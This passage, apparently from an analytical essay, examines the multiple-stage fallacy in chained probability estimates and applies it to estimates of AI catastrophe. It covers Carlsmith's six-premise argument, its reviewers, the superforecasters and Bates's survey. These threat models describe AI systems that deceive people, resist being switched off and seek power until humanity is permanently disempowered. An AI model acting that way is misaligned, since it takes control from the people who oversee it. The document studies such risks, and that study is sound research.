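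Kaufman thought that two alleged failures were too few to condemn the method, and he gave a counterexample. Web developers routinely estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares who get through each step, and he said this works much better than guessing the total. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the approach all the time. Both examples support the arithmetic. But people estimating the chance of revival after cryonic preservation cannot measure each step on thousands of cases, as web developers can, or soon learn whether they were right, as tournament forecasters do.

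### The exact rule and the opposite error

Other defenders pointed out that the formula is not an approximation. For any four events,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Multiplying the probability of each stage, given the stages before it, follows the chain rule of probability. Like the product of Drake's fl, fi and fc, it doesn't require the events to be independent. If the product misstates the chance that all the stages happen, at least one factor is wrong. If every factor is right and the product still understates the chance of the outcome, the outcome must be able to happen another way. The name "fallacy" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that multiplying stages is itself a mistake. Some commenters complained that the label let people dismiss an estimate without saying which number was wrong, as Yudkowsky had done with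 Kaufman's.

The same trick can also make an estimate too high. In the LessWrong discussion of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, where Yudkowsky had first objected to Kaufman's method, one commenter calculated the effect in both directions. If people refuse to go above 99% for any step, a process with a hundred steps gets at most a 37% chance. If they refuse to go below 1% for any route, an outcome with a hundred independent routes gets at least a 63% chance. If each route really has a 0.1% chance, the total should be under 10%, so refusing to go below 1% makes the estimate more than six times too high.

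This second error is harder to catch because people seldom write the calculation down. They say there are many ways for something to happen and let the listener feel that it must be likely.

The same question can be put in either framing, because a chain can fail in many ways. For cryonics to succeed, the paperwork, the freezing, the company and the technology must all work. For it to fail permanently, every method of recovering the information in the brain must fail, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky said in the 2012 discussion that he could make cryonics sound almost certain by lumping the failures together and listing the paths to success one by one, but that he didn't do so because he doesn't lie. Another participant suggested listing both in detail, which seems better.

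### What people get wrong about combined events

Psychologists had been studying such judgments long before 2016. Their best-established result is that people tend to rate chains of events as too likely, which seems at first to contradict Yudkowsky.

Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) asked people to choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe the bets:

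| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, replacing it each time | 48% |
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven-draw streak to the single draw, and the single draw to the seven tries, so they picked the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the probability of success on one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little. They expected the same habit to make planners too optimistic about projects in which everything must go right, and to make engineers underestimate the risk from reactors in which any one of many parts can fail.

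Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, tested smaller probabilities. He showed volunteers at the University of Oregon three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would land in the black. These are the average answers for sets of three identical spinners:

| Chance for each spinner | True chance for all three | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
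| 50% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% |

The error grew from less than threefold to about fortyfold as the events became rarer. Only 22% of the volunteers always kept to the rule that three events together can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Those who mostly kept to it still estimated about 2% when the correct probability was 0.2%. Presenting the spinners as a $100 lottery or as a leak from a toxic landfill made no clear difference.

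Breaking the same rule is called the **conjunction fallacy**. In the standard example, from Tversky and Kahneman's later work, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about discrimination as a student. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail makes the story more convincing even though it makes the event less probable.

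In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience with the individual events. Their estimates of the probability that the events would occur together then tracked the true probabilities more closely, but were still too high by just as much.

These results are compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy because the tasks differ. Fischhoff's volunteers judged the whole chain by intuition, whereas Kaufman judged each step and multiplied the estimates with a calculator, which removes the error that Fischhoff measured. The volunteers judged single spinners quite accurately, except that they rated the smallest sectors too high, so multiplying their own answers would have been much more accurate than their intuition. But Yudkowsky was talking about stages whose probabilities nobody can see, as the volunteers could with a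 spinner, and none of these experiments tests whether people push their estimates of such stages towards the middle.

### What happens when people split an event into parts

*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, reports that people judge a hypothesis more probable when its components are listed, and less probable when the components of the alternative are listed, even when the components add up to the same thing. For example, people asked about the probability of death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" give a higher figure than people asked about "natural causes".

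One possible explanation is that people take the experimenter's list as a hint. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had each participant take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants had no reason to treat that digit as a hint, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Kaufman's 24 questions are all about ways to fail, so this research supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that the list itself made failure look more likely. But Wisniewski and co-authors found that spelling out atypical examples made an event seem less likely, so a long list of far-fetched routes to a disaster might lower people's estimates of the disaster's probability.

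Researchers have tested whether decomposition makes estimates more accurate by using quantities that can be looked up. Early problems included how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970 (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994). In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and found that breaking the problem into factors improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on six others. New experiments with 280 people, 10 problems and 1,078 estimates again showed a benefit for extreme, uncertain quantities. A later review, *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), reports that decomposition reduced error by an average of 35% across nine comparisons.

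MacGregor's handbook chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. If estimates of ten factors are each off by about 10% in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically within about 40% of the truth. If all ten are 10% too low, the product is about a third of the true value. Habitually shading every stage's probability towards the middle produces correlated errors of this kind.

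### Chains of rare and unprecedented events

The decomposition studies are encouraging for very uncertain estimates, but the quantities they call "extreme" are usually numbers in the millions. A guess at Polaroid sales can be far too high or far too low, whereas a probability can't exceed 100%. A stage with a true probability of 98% can be overestimated by at most two percentage points but underestimated by far more, so errors on near-certain stages tend to pull the product down.

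Middling probabilities tend to make the final estimate too high when the stages are unlikely. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, each with a true chance of 1%, so that the chance of all three is one in a million. A forecaster who won't go below 5% for any step gets one in 8,000, which is 125 times too high. Fischhoff's volunteers also overestimated the smallest sectors. Yudkowsky is therefore right that middling probabilities can drive any estimate towards zero if there are enough stages, but for a given list of stages they make the estimate too low only when the true probabilities are mostly high. Telling which way the bias runs requires some idea of the true probabilities, and for an unprecedented event those are in dispute.

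Forecasters also find it harder to update on earlier stages when an event is unprecedented. Silver had six or eight comparable candidates and still misjudged what Trump's early success would mean. A forecaster with no comparable cases has to imagine being surprised several times in a row and guess what he would have learned from them.

### What an outsider can check

Kaufman said in a footnote that his probabilities were conditional, so readers can check that much. Whether he updated far enough depends on his judgment, though the numbers can provide some evidence. If several stages test the same underlying thing, as Trump's did, the conditional probabilities should rise from one stage to the next, and a flat 50% at every stage is suspicious.

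Readers can also easily see whether an estimate includes other routes to the outcome, and anyone can propose a missing one. It still takes judgment to decide how likely that route is and how much to allow for routes nobody has thought of.

A reader can test middling probabilities by merging or splitting some stages and asking the forecaster again. Someone who gives ten stages 80% each, which multiply to about 11%, but puts the whole event at 40% is being inconsistent. The test doesn't show which estimate to give up, since people tend to overestimate a chain when they judge it directly. Only evidence about a particular stage can settle whether its 80% should have been 95%, and that evidence sometimes arrives before the final outcome. Silver's 50% for each of the last two stages looked doubtful two months before Trump clinched the nomination, because anyone could compare the implied 25% with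 the market's price.

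## The six-step estimate of AI catastrophe and its reviewers, 2018 to 2023

In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a letter in the January 2018 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, Uri Kartoun asked computer scientists to develop a Drake equation for AI. He hoped it would stimulate debate and estimate the risk before the technology became widespread, but he suggested no factors. The computer scientist David Parnas, whose article Kartoun was answering, replied that nobody had properly defined "artificial intelligence", and that without a definition no formula could reliably predict the risk of using it.

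The essayist Rohit Krishnan did propose factors. Krishnan (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, offered this formula:

Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

The nine factors are the probabilities that an AI is really intelligent (I), has goals of its own (A1), can act effectively in the world (A2), is uncontrollable (U1), is the only one of its kind (U2), has an alien morality (A3), improves itself (S), deceives people (D) and develops fast (F). Krishnan assumed they are independent. He also said he wasn't very worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, because anyone estimating one factor would naturally allow for the others. But an estimate that allows for the others is a conditional probability, so he didn't need to assume independence.

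A bigger problem is that a catastrophe may not require all nine. Several AIs might cooperate against people, for example, which would make U2 unnecessary. Krishnan mentions this argument but calls it speculative. Nine factors at 80% each multiply to 13%, but if uniqueness, self-improvement and speed aren't necessary, the other six multiply to 26%. A commenter on the Manifold Markets prediction market *Which "Scary AI Equation" will become the most well-known equivalent* made the same complaint about Krishnan's equation and an earlier one by Jon Evans. Traders there put a 70% chance on no such equation becoming established.

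Krishnan's own numbers gave a lower risk than most other estimates, but he wrote that listing the variables had made him "vastly more sympathetic" to worries he had at first thought silly.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The commenter on Manifold preferred a breakdown by Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) examines one route to disaster. A capable AI with the wrong goals may try to take power from people and keep it, because power is useful for almost any goal. Such an AI would work against people trying to fix the problem, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't act against the people cleaning it up.

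His argument concerns what he calls **APS systems**, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their model of the world is good enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people, including what would happen if they tried to stop people from switching them off.

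The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith admits that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise, so he only partly meets Parnas's demand for a definition.

He then gives six premises and his credence in each, meaning his confidence that it is true, as a probability. Each credence assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The short names are the ones his reviewers used.

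| Premise | What it says will happen by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
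| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's future potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a probability of about 5% by 2070.

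### Where the credences came from

Only Carlsmith's figure for timelines draws on other people's numbers, all of them forecasts. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's model put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 at more than 65%. The median forecast on the site Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2038. In a 2017 survey, the median expert probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. But the experts gave only 3% or 10% for the "full automation of labor" by the same year. Carlsmith noticed the inconsistency and advised against giving the survey much weight.

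He supported the other five credences with arguments. On incentives, he thought planning and strategic awareness would be useful for many tasks, but left a 20% chance that collections of specialized programs could do the work without them. He put alignment difficulty at 40%. He expected it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power, but an AI only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and ordinary testing might catch many of the AIs that wouldn't.

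For high-impact failures, he weighed some developers' carelessness against everyone's strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He put disempowerment at 40% because $1 trillion in damage, which he noted is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. On whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, he wrote that he hadn't "thought about this one very much".

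So the 5% is a compact record of one well-informed person's judgement.

### How firmly he held the numbers

Carlsmith wrote that his numbers "should be held very lightly" and that he gave them because a phrase like "significant risk" is even less clear. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Fairly modest changes to each premise can produce such a range, since six credences of 46% multiply to about 1% and six of 86% multiply to about 40%.

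He also described the product as a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

He also wrote a three-step version to guard against the bias that comes from having many steps. He gave 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a catastrophe from deployed systems, which multiply to about 5%, the same as the six-step estimate. The agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he already knew the six-step answer and was trying to be consistent. He didn't think the exercise did "all that much" to remove bias.

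Shortening the list also has a drawback, because someone who compresses an argument into one or two premises can easily forget how many conditions it depends on. Carlsmith made this point in the report and again in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he acknowledged questions about the multiple-stage fallacy. His point seems right, given how far Fischhoff's volunteers overestimated the chance that three spinners would all land in the black.

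In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't update the six published credences, so readers can't tell which ones had changed. The total could double without a dramatic change of mind, since he could have raised disempowerment alone from 40% to 80%, or every premise except the last by between 6 and 12 percentage points.

### Soares's 77%

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the draft. One of the most pessimistic was Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) used the three-step version and gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, a figure he thought was a little low.

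Swapping one of Soares's numbers at a time into Carlsmith's chain shows where the gap comes from:

| Version | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Catastrophe from deployed systems | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 35% | 20% | 4.6% |
| With Soares's timelines | 85% | 35% | 20% | 6.0% |
| With Soares's alignment difficulty | 65% | 95% | 20% | 12% |
| With Soares's catastrophe | 65% | 35% | 95% | 22% |
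| Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% | 77% |

Most of the disagreement is about what happens after people have built a dangerous system, and hardly any is about when AI will arrive. The last two steps are hard to separate, though, because Soares used his own idea of a dangerous AI instead of Carlsmith's APS systems, and he suspected that this had moved some of the disagreement from one step to the other.

Carlsmith replied to the review point by point. Soares expected alignment to be too hard to solve in the short time between one team building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one, though he didn't expect its difficulty to be unprecedented. Carlsmith expected years of work with gradually improving systems, during which researchers would learn from real failures and get help from weaker AIs.

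Soares and Carlsmith made the most progress on warning shots, meaning failures bad enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Soares predicted that society would waste them. He wrote that the coronavirus had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet the world still wouldn't ban research on making viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong reaction to nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and expected the response to include research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that this might change minds but didn't think it would happen, because few systems would be able to do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

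The dispute that had looked political was therefore partly about how abruptly AI abilities increase. Carlsmith and Soares would not have learned this by comparing their estimates of 5% and 77%. But finding the disagreement didn't resolve it, and neither could propose an experiment that would. Carlsmith thought that he gave more weight than Soares to optimistic answers on many separate questions, and that these differences added up.

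### Soares's objection to the method

Soares also thought that the multiple-stage fallacy had pushed Carlsmith's answer down. He worried that the 5% came mostly from a habit of keeping every step's probability near 50%. Multiplying six steps at 50% gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, so Carlsmith's 5% is between the two.

He tested himself by quickly estimating all six premises, and got 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. These multiply to 69%, eight percentage points below his three-step estimate of 77%. He had predicted a drop, and it is much smaller than the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. But this isn't a fair test of the habit, because he gave two premises 100%, which someone with the habit wouldn't do.

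Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, to counter any tendency to treat low numbers as the more sceptical choice. Soares answered that this didn't help, because in that version a single piece of good luck is enough for humanity to survive. He suggested a chain in which survival needs everything to go well:

- People have at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
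- The technical problem of alignment is fairly easy (75%).
- The research community takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%).

These illustrative figures give a 22.5% chance of survival, and therefore a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but denied that survival needs all three conditions. People might get through with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Soares's chain omits such ways to survive, and Carlsmith's has the similar flaw of omitting ways to fail. Including the other ways to survive can change Soares's result a great deal. If humanity certainly survives when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance otherwise, the probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, rather than 22.5%.

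Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A good breakdown should reflect how many separate things a claim requires. If one hidden fact links several steps, it should become a step of its own. In Trump's case, that would mean first asking how likely he was to be a really effective campaigner. For AI, the hidden facts Carlsmith suggested included very rapid progress, general incompetence in society, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general.

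### The other reviewers

The twelve reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%. The table shows six of these totals. Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers, and Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo are forecasters. The engineer, who worked on an AI research team, stayed anonymous.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
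|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Wallace and the engineer both estimated the risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace put only a 10% chance on APS systems becoming possible by 2070, but thought these systems would almost certainly do great damage if people had strong incentives to build them and safe ones proved much harder to make. The engineer was confident that APS systems would come, but thought that warning shots and the response to them would prevent serious failures. If someone built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace's numbers would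 imply a 17% risk and the engineer's 2.5%.

Thorstad's total depends almost entirely on two entries, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been 0.7%, about 32,000 times as high. He doubted that AI systems would tend to seek power at all, and that any loss of human power would be permanent. One commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* laughed at the total and recommended calibration training. Another replied that extreme credences are fine in principle, since anyone who considers millions of possibilities has to give most of them a tiny probability. That is true, but giving alignment difficulty 0.1% means being 99.9% sure about a question on which other informed people said 75% or 80%.

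Lifland objected to the framing for a reason close to Soares's. He thought that a list of steps to catastrophe leads people to look for steps that might fail, and that they should also ask what it would take to reach a world where catastrophe is very unlikely.

### The superforecasters

Most of these reviewers already worked on AI risk or knew people who did, a bias Carlsmith also acknowledged in his own circle. So Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them, ten classed as AI experts, answered the questions independently in September 2022. They and some others then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and Good Judgment took the median of everyone's final answers in May 2023.

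| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps, but they reached a similar estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, 10% compared with his 14%. They differed mainly on whether people would regain control after such a disaster. The superforecasters thought this almost certain, while Carlsmith put the odds close to even.

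The superforecasters also gave only 40% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regarded this as largely an ethical question, so he gave less weight to their forecasting record. He also noted that superforecasters have less of a record on questions decades away, and he hadn't found their written arguments persuasive. He moved only somewhat toward their view, but said the exercise had made him a little more sceptical of his own.

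### Products and direct estimates

The superforecasters' medians for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer for the overall risk was 1%. Medians don't multiply in the way that individual credences do, so this gap isn't enough to show the multiple-stage fallacy. In the September 2022 answers, the product of the medians was higher than the median total, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%.

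Comparing the two figures for one person at a time is more informative. Most of the superforecasters gave a total that equals their product, presumably because they had multiplied, so they provide no comparison. The others, and the reviewers who reported a separate view, look like this:

| Person | Product of six steps | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | closer to "a couple percent" |
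| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 69% | over 77% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The two largest gaps probably come from misunderstandings. AI expert 9 put the last premise at 10% even if all the earlier ones came true, so the total can be at most 10%, not 15%. AI expert 4 gave 5% and 6% to the last two premises, which limits the total to 0.3%. Both may have answered the later questions without assuming the earlier premises were true.

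Four of the remaining five people gave a higher overall estimate than their product. Garfinkel had expected a couple of percent and was surprised by his 0.4%. In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he was sympathetic to the idea that the many steps had biased his estimate downward, and Carlsmith agreed. Kokotajlo wrote there that his real view was more pessimistic than his product, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy.

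Five people is a very small sample, and the gap doesn't show which figure is wrong. People who estimate the probability of a chain of events directly tend to overestimate it, so Garfinkel's couple of percent could be too high and 0.4% more accurate. Some of the difference may also come from scenarios outside the six premises, which an overall estimate can include. The pattern fits Soares's suspicion about the direction of the bias, but apart from the probable misunderstandings, the largest gap is about a factor of five, far smaller than the reviewers' disagreements with one another.

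The superforecasters also answered a shorter pair of questions. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. These multiply to 2.4%, twelve times the product of their medians on Carlsmith's premises. The short version allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and doesn't require a trillion-dollar failure first. It also sets a stricter threshold for AI, which may be why they gave AGI only a 40% chance by 2070 but APS systems 80%. Because the two versions differ in all these ways, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer steps.

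### Comparison with the Drake equation

Carlsmith's chain looks like Drake's, but several of Drake's factors have no counterpart in it.

| Drake equation | Carlsmith's premises |
|---|---|
| R*, a rate that astronomers have measured | None, because there is one planet and one attempt |
| fp and ne, partly measured | Timelines and incentives, based on forecasts and argument |
| fl, fi and fc, each conditional on the earlier steps, with no data | Alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment, each conditional on the earlier steps, with no data |
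| L, a length of time with no fixed upper limit | None, apart from the 2070 deadline |
| None | Catastrophe, which is partly a value judgement |
| N, which can be any size | A probability, which can't exceed 1 |

In Drake's equation, a large R* or L can make up for a small fraction elsewhere, but Carlsmith's factors are all probabilities, so none can offset a low one. Every premise below 100% lowers the product, and a single very low estimate, such as Thorstad's 0.1%, is enough to make the total negligible.

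Because a probability can't exceed 1, the estimate of catastrophe also can't have the long tail of high values found in the 2018 model of the galaxy. A best guess of 5% can be too low by at most a factor of 20, but it could be too high by any factor.

Carlsmith has no measured factor to start from, but his estimate has an end date, 2070, which astronomers' estimates of fi lack. He chose that date partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right.

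A reader commenting on Krishnan's essay pointed out that the values in Drake's equation don't depend on the people estimating them, whereas people can respond to AI as it develops, and may use AI to help them. Carlsmith allows for this in his 65% estimate for high-impact failures, where he assumes that people will have seen smaller failures first and may have acted on them. If developers changed what they build because of a 5% risk estimate, their response would help make that estimate too high.

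## The 2018 method applied to AI risk in 2022

Carlsmith and his reviewers each gave one number per step, and their overall estimates differed enormously. In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, treated this kind of disagreement as a distribution, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had done with estimates about alien civilizations. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, named after their paper, concludes that the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, almost ten times lower than most experts thought.

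Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund put the chance of such a catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, at 15%. It said that moving this estimate below 7% or above 35% would be a major update, and that lowering it to 3% would change the fund's direction. FTX collapsed that November and the fund closed with it, but Open Philanthropy held a similar contest the next year. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists the essay as one of six winners from 135 submissions. It won a third prize of $25,000, though Schukraft notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

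### The survey and the simulation

Bates began by looking for existing estimates. In *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* (2022), a reader pointed him to a spreadsheet of the reviewers' figures for Carlsmith's premises. But Carlsmith had asked about catastrophe by 2070, whether or not anyone had built AGI by then, while the fund wanted the risk once AGI exists, with no deadline. So Bates surveyed readers of the forum and two related sites, LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten. Forty-two people replied, and 14 of them called themselves full or marginal experts.

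His questions drop Carlsmith's timelines premise and add a step to separate accidents from deliberate misuse. Each step assumes the ones above it.

| Step, given that AGI exists | All 42 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than misaligned but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
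| AGI gets access to something that lets it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Overall risk, asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Because of the third step, "low risk" refers only to the risk of an accident, and a higher chance that people misuse AGI on purpose lowers the estimate. The survey's averages imply about a 27% chance that the first two steps happen and somebody then gives AGI a catastrophic task, and the 18.7% figure does not include that chance.

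Bates then resampled the answers to get 5,000 products, each combining six answers from respondents picked at random. About 51% of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds of all 5,000 was 1.6%. (His computer refused to take a 5,000th root, so he approximated it. A commenter pointed out that averaging the logarithms would have done the job.)

He explains the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% by saying that high and low answers don't cancel out. Six steps at 60% multiply to about 5%. If one of the answers drawn is 10% instead, the product falls below 1%, and a later draw of 100% leaves it there. A high-risk world therefore needs six high answers, since one low answer is enough to make the risk low. He compares AI to a team that has to win an elimination tournament rather than a league, where even the best team often loses the tournament.

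### The case for looking at the whole distribution

Bates's main claim was that a spread of risks can guide decisions that an average can't, and he didn't want readers to fixate on the 1.6%. He made his best argument for this in a reply to a commenter. Suppose an estate agent says that houses in a neighbourhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, and all the others 1%. No house has a 10% risk, so everybody should find out who wired their house. Owners of Smith houses should rewire or sell, and the other owners can more or less relax.

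For the average risk to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, rewiring costs $40,000, and the owner plans to stay for a year. Rewiring a house without knowing who wired it prevents an expected loss of $27,000, which is less than the work costs. Rewiring a known Smith house prevents an expected loss of $147,000. Learning who did the wiring is therefore worth almost $20,000 on average, even though the risk for an unchecked house is still 10%, as it was before the builder spoke.

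Bates recommends that funders likewise prepare one plan for a high-risk world, which might mean giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI, and another for a low-risk world, where society could treat AGI roughly as it treats natural pandemics. He also recommends spending more to learn which world this is, since the answer could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions. He says most work on reducing the risk would still be worth funding if the risk were 1.6%. He compares this risk to that of donating bone marrow to a stranger, saying he would have to think very hard if a doctor told him the operation had a 1.6% chance of killing him.

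To find the most informative questions, he compared the simulated worlds with a risk under 3% to those with a risk over 35%. Leaving aside deliberate misuse, the step that best separated the two groups was whether people could contain an AGI that was trying to take over. He suggests that if the chance of containing it is about 60% or better, we very likely live in a safe world. That seems too strong, because with the other five steps at the survey's averages, a 40% chance of failing to contain it still gives a total risk of 13%.

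He ran several checks on the result:

- Using only the experts' answers, between 35% and 40% of the simulated worlds had a risk under 3%, and the share was similar when he used Carlsmith's and the reviewers' figures with their odds raised by half.
- He varied each of Carlsmith's own figures by at most 1%. The results stayed close to Carlsmith's, so the method doesn't create a wide spread when the inputs don't have one.
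- He merged some steps, leaving four instead of six. Fewer worlds had a very low risk, but the geometric mean of odds hardly moved.

These checks make it unlikely that a spreadsheet error or a quirk of the survey produced the skewed distribution. But they all draw each step's answer independently of the others, so they can't test whether independence is a reasonable assumption. They also don't show whether 1.6% is the right number to take from the distribution.

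### One event is different from billions of planets

The probability of a single event, when someone is unsure of it, is the mean of the values it might have. If there is an even chance that a coin is fair and an even chance that it has two heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is half of 50% plus half of 100%, or 75%. For two uncertain factors X and Y, the mean of the product is

mean of (X × Y) = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

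The covariance measures how much X and Y tend to be high or low together. It is zero when they are independent, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means. The same holds for six independent factors. Replacing six point estimates with independent ranges that have the same means therefore leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged, however wide the ranges are.

Suppose an outcome requires two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so a forecaster who used only the averages would give the outcome a 25% chance.

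| How the two steps are related | Possible products | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1%, 9%, 9% or 81% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Always match | 1% or 81% | 41% | 17% |
| Always opposite | 9% | 9% | 9% |

In the independent case, three of the four equally likely products are below 10%, so most worlds are fairly safe, as Bates says. The probability that both steps happen is still 25%, because the product in the one dangerous world is 81%, which raises the average.

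High draws can't make up for a low one in the same chain, but they do offset it in the average over all chains. Suppose that each of six steps is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, which averages 60%. The median product is 0.8%, far below the 4.7% that comes from multiplying the six averages. But the mean product equals that 4.7%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the 11% of chains that have at most one low draw.

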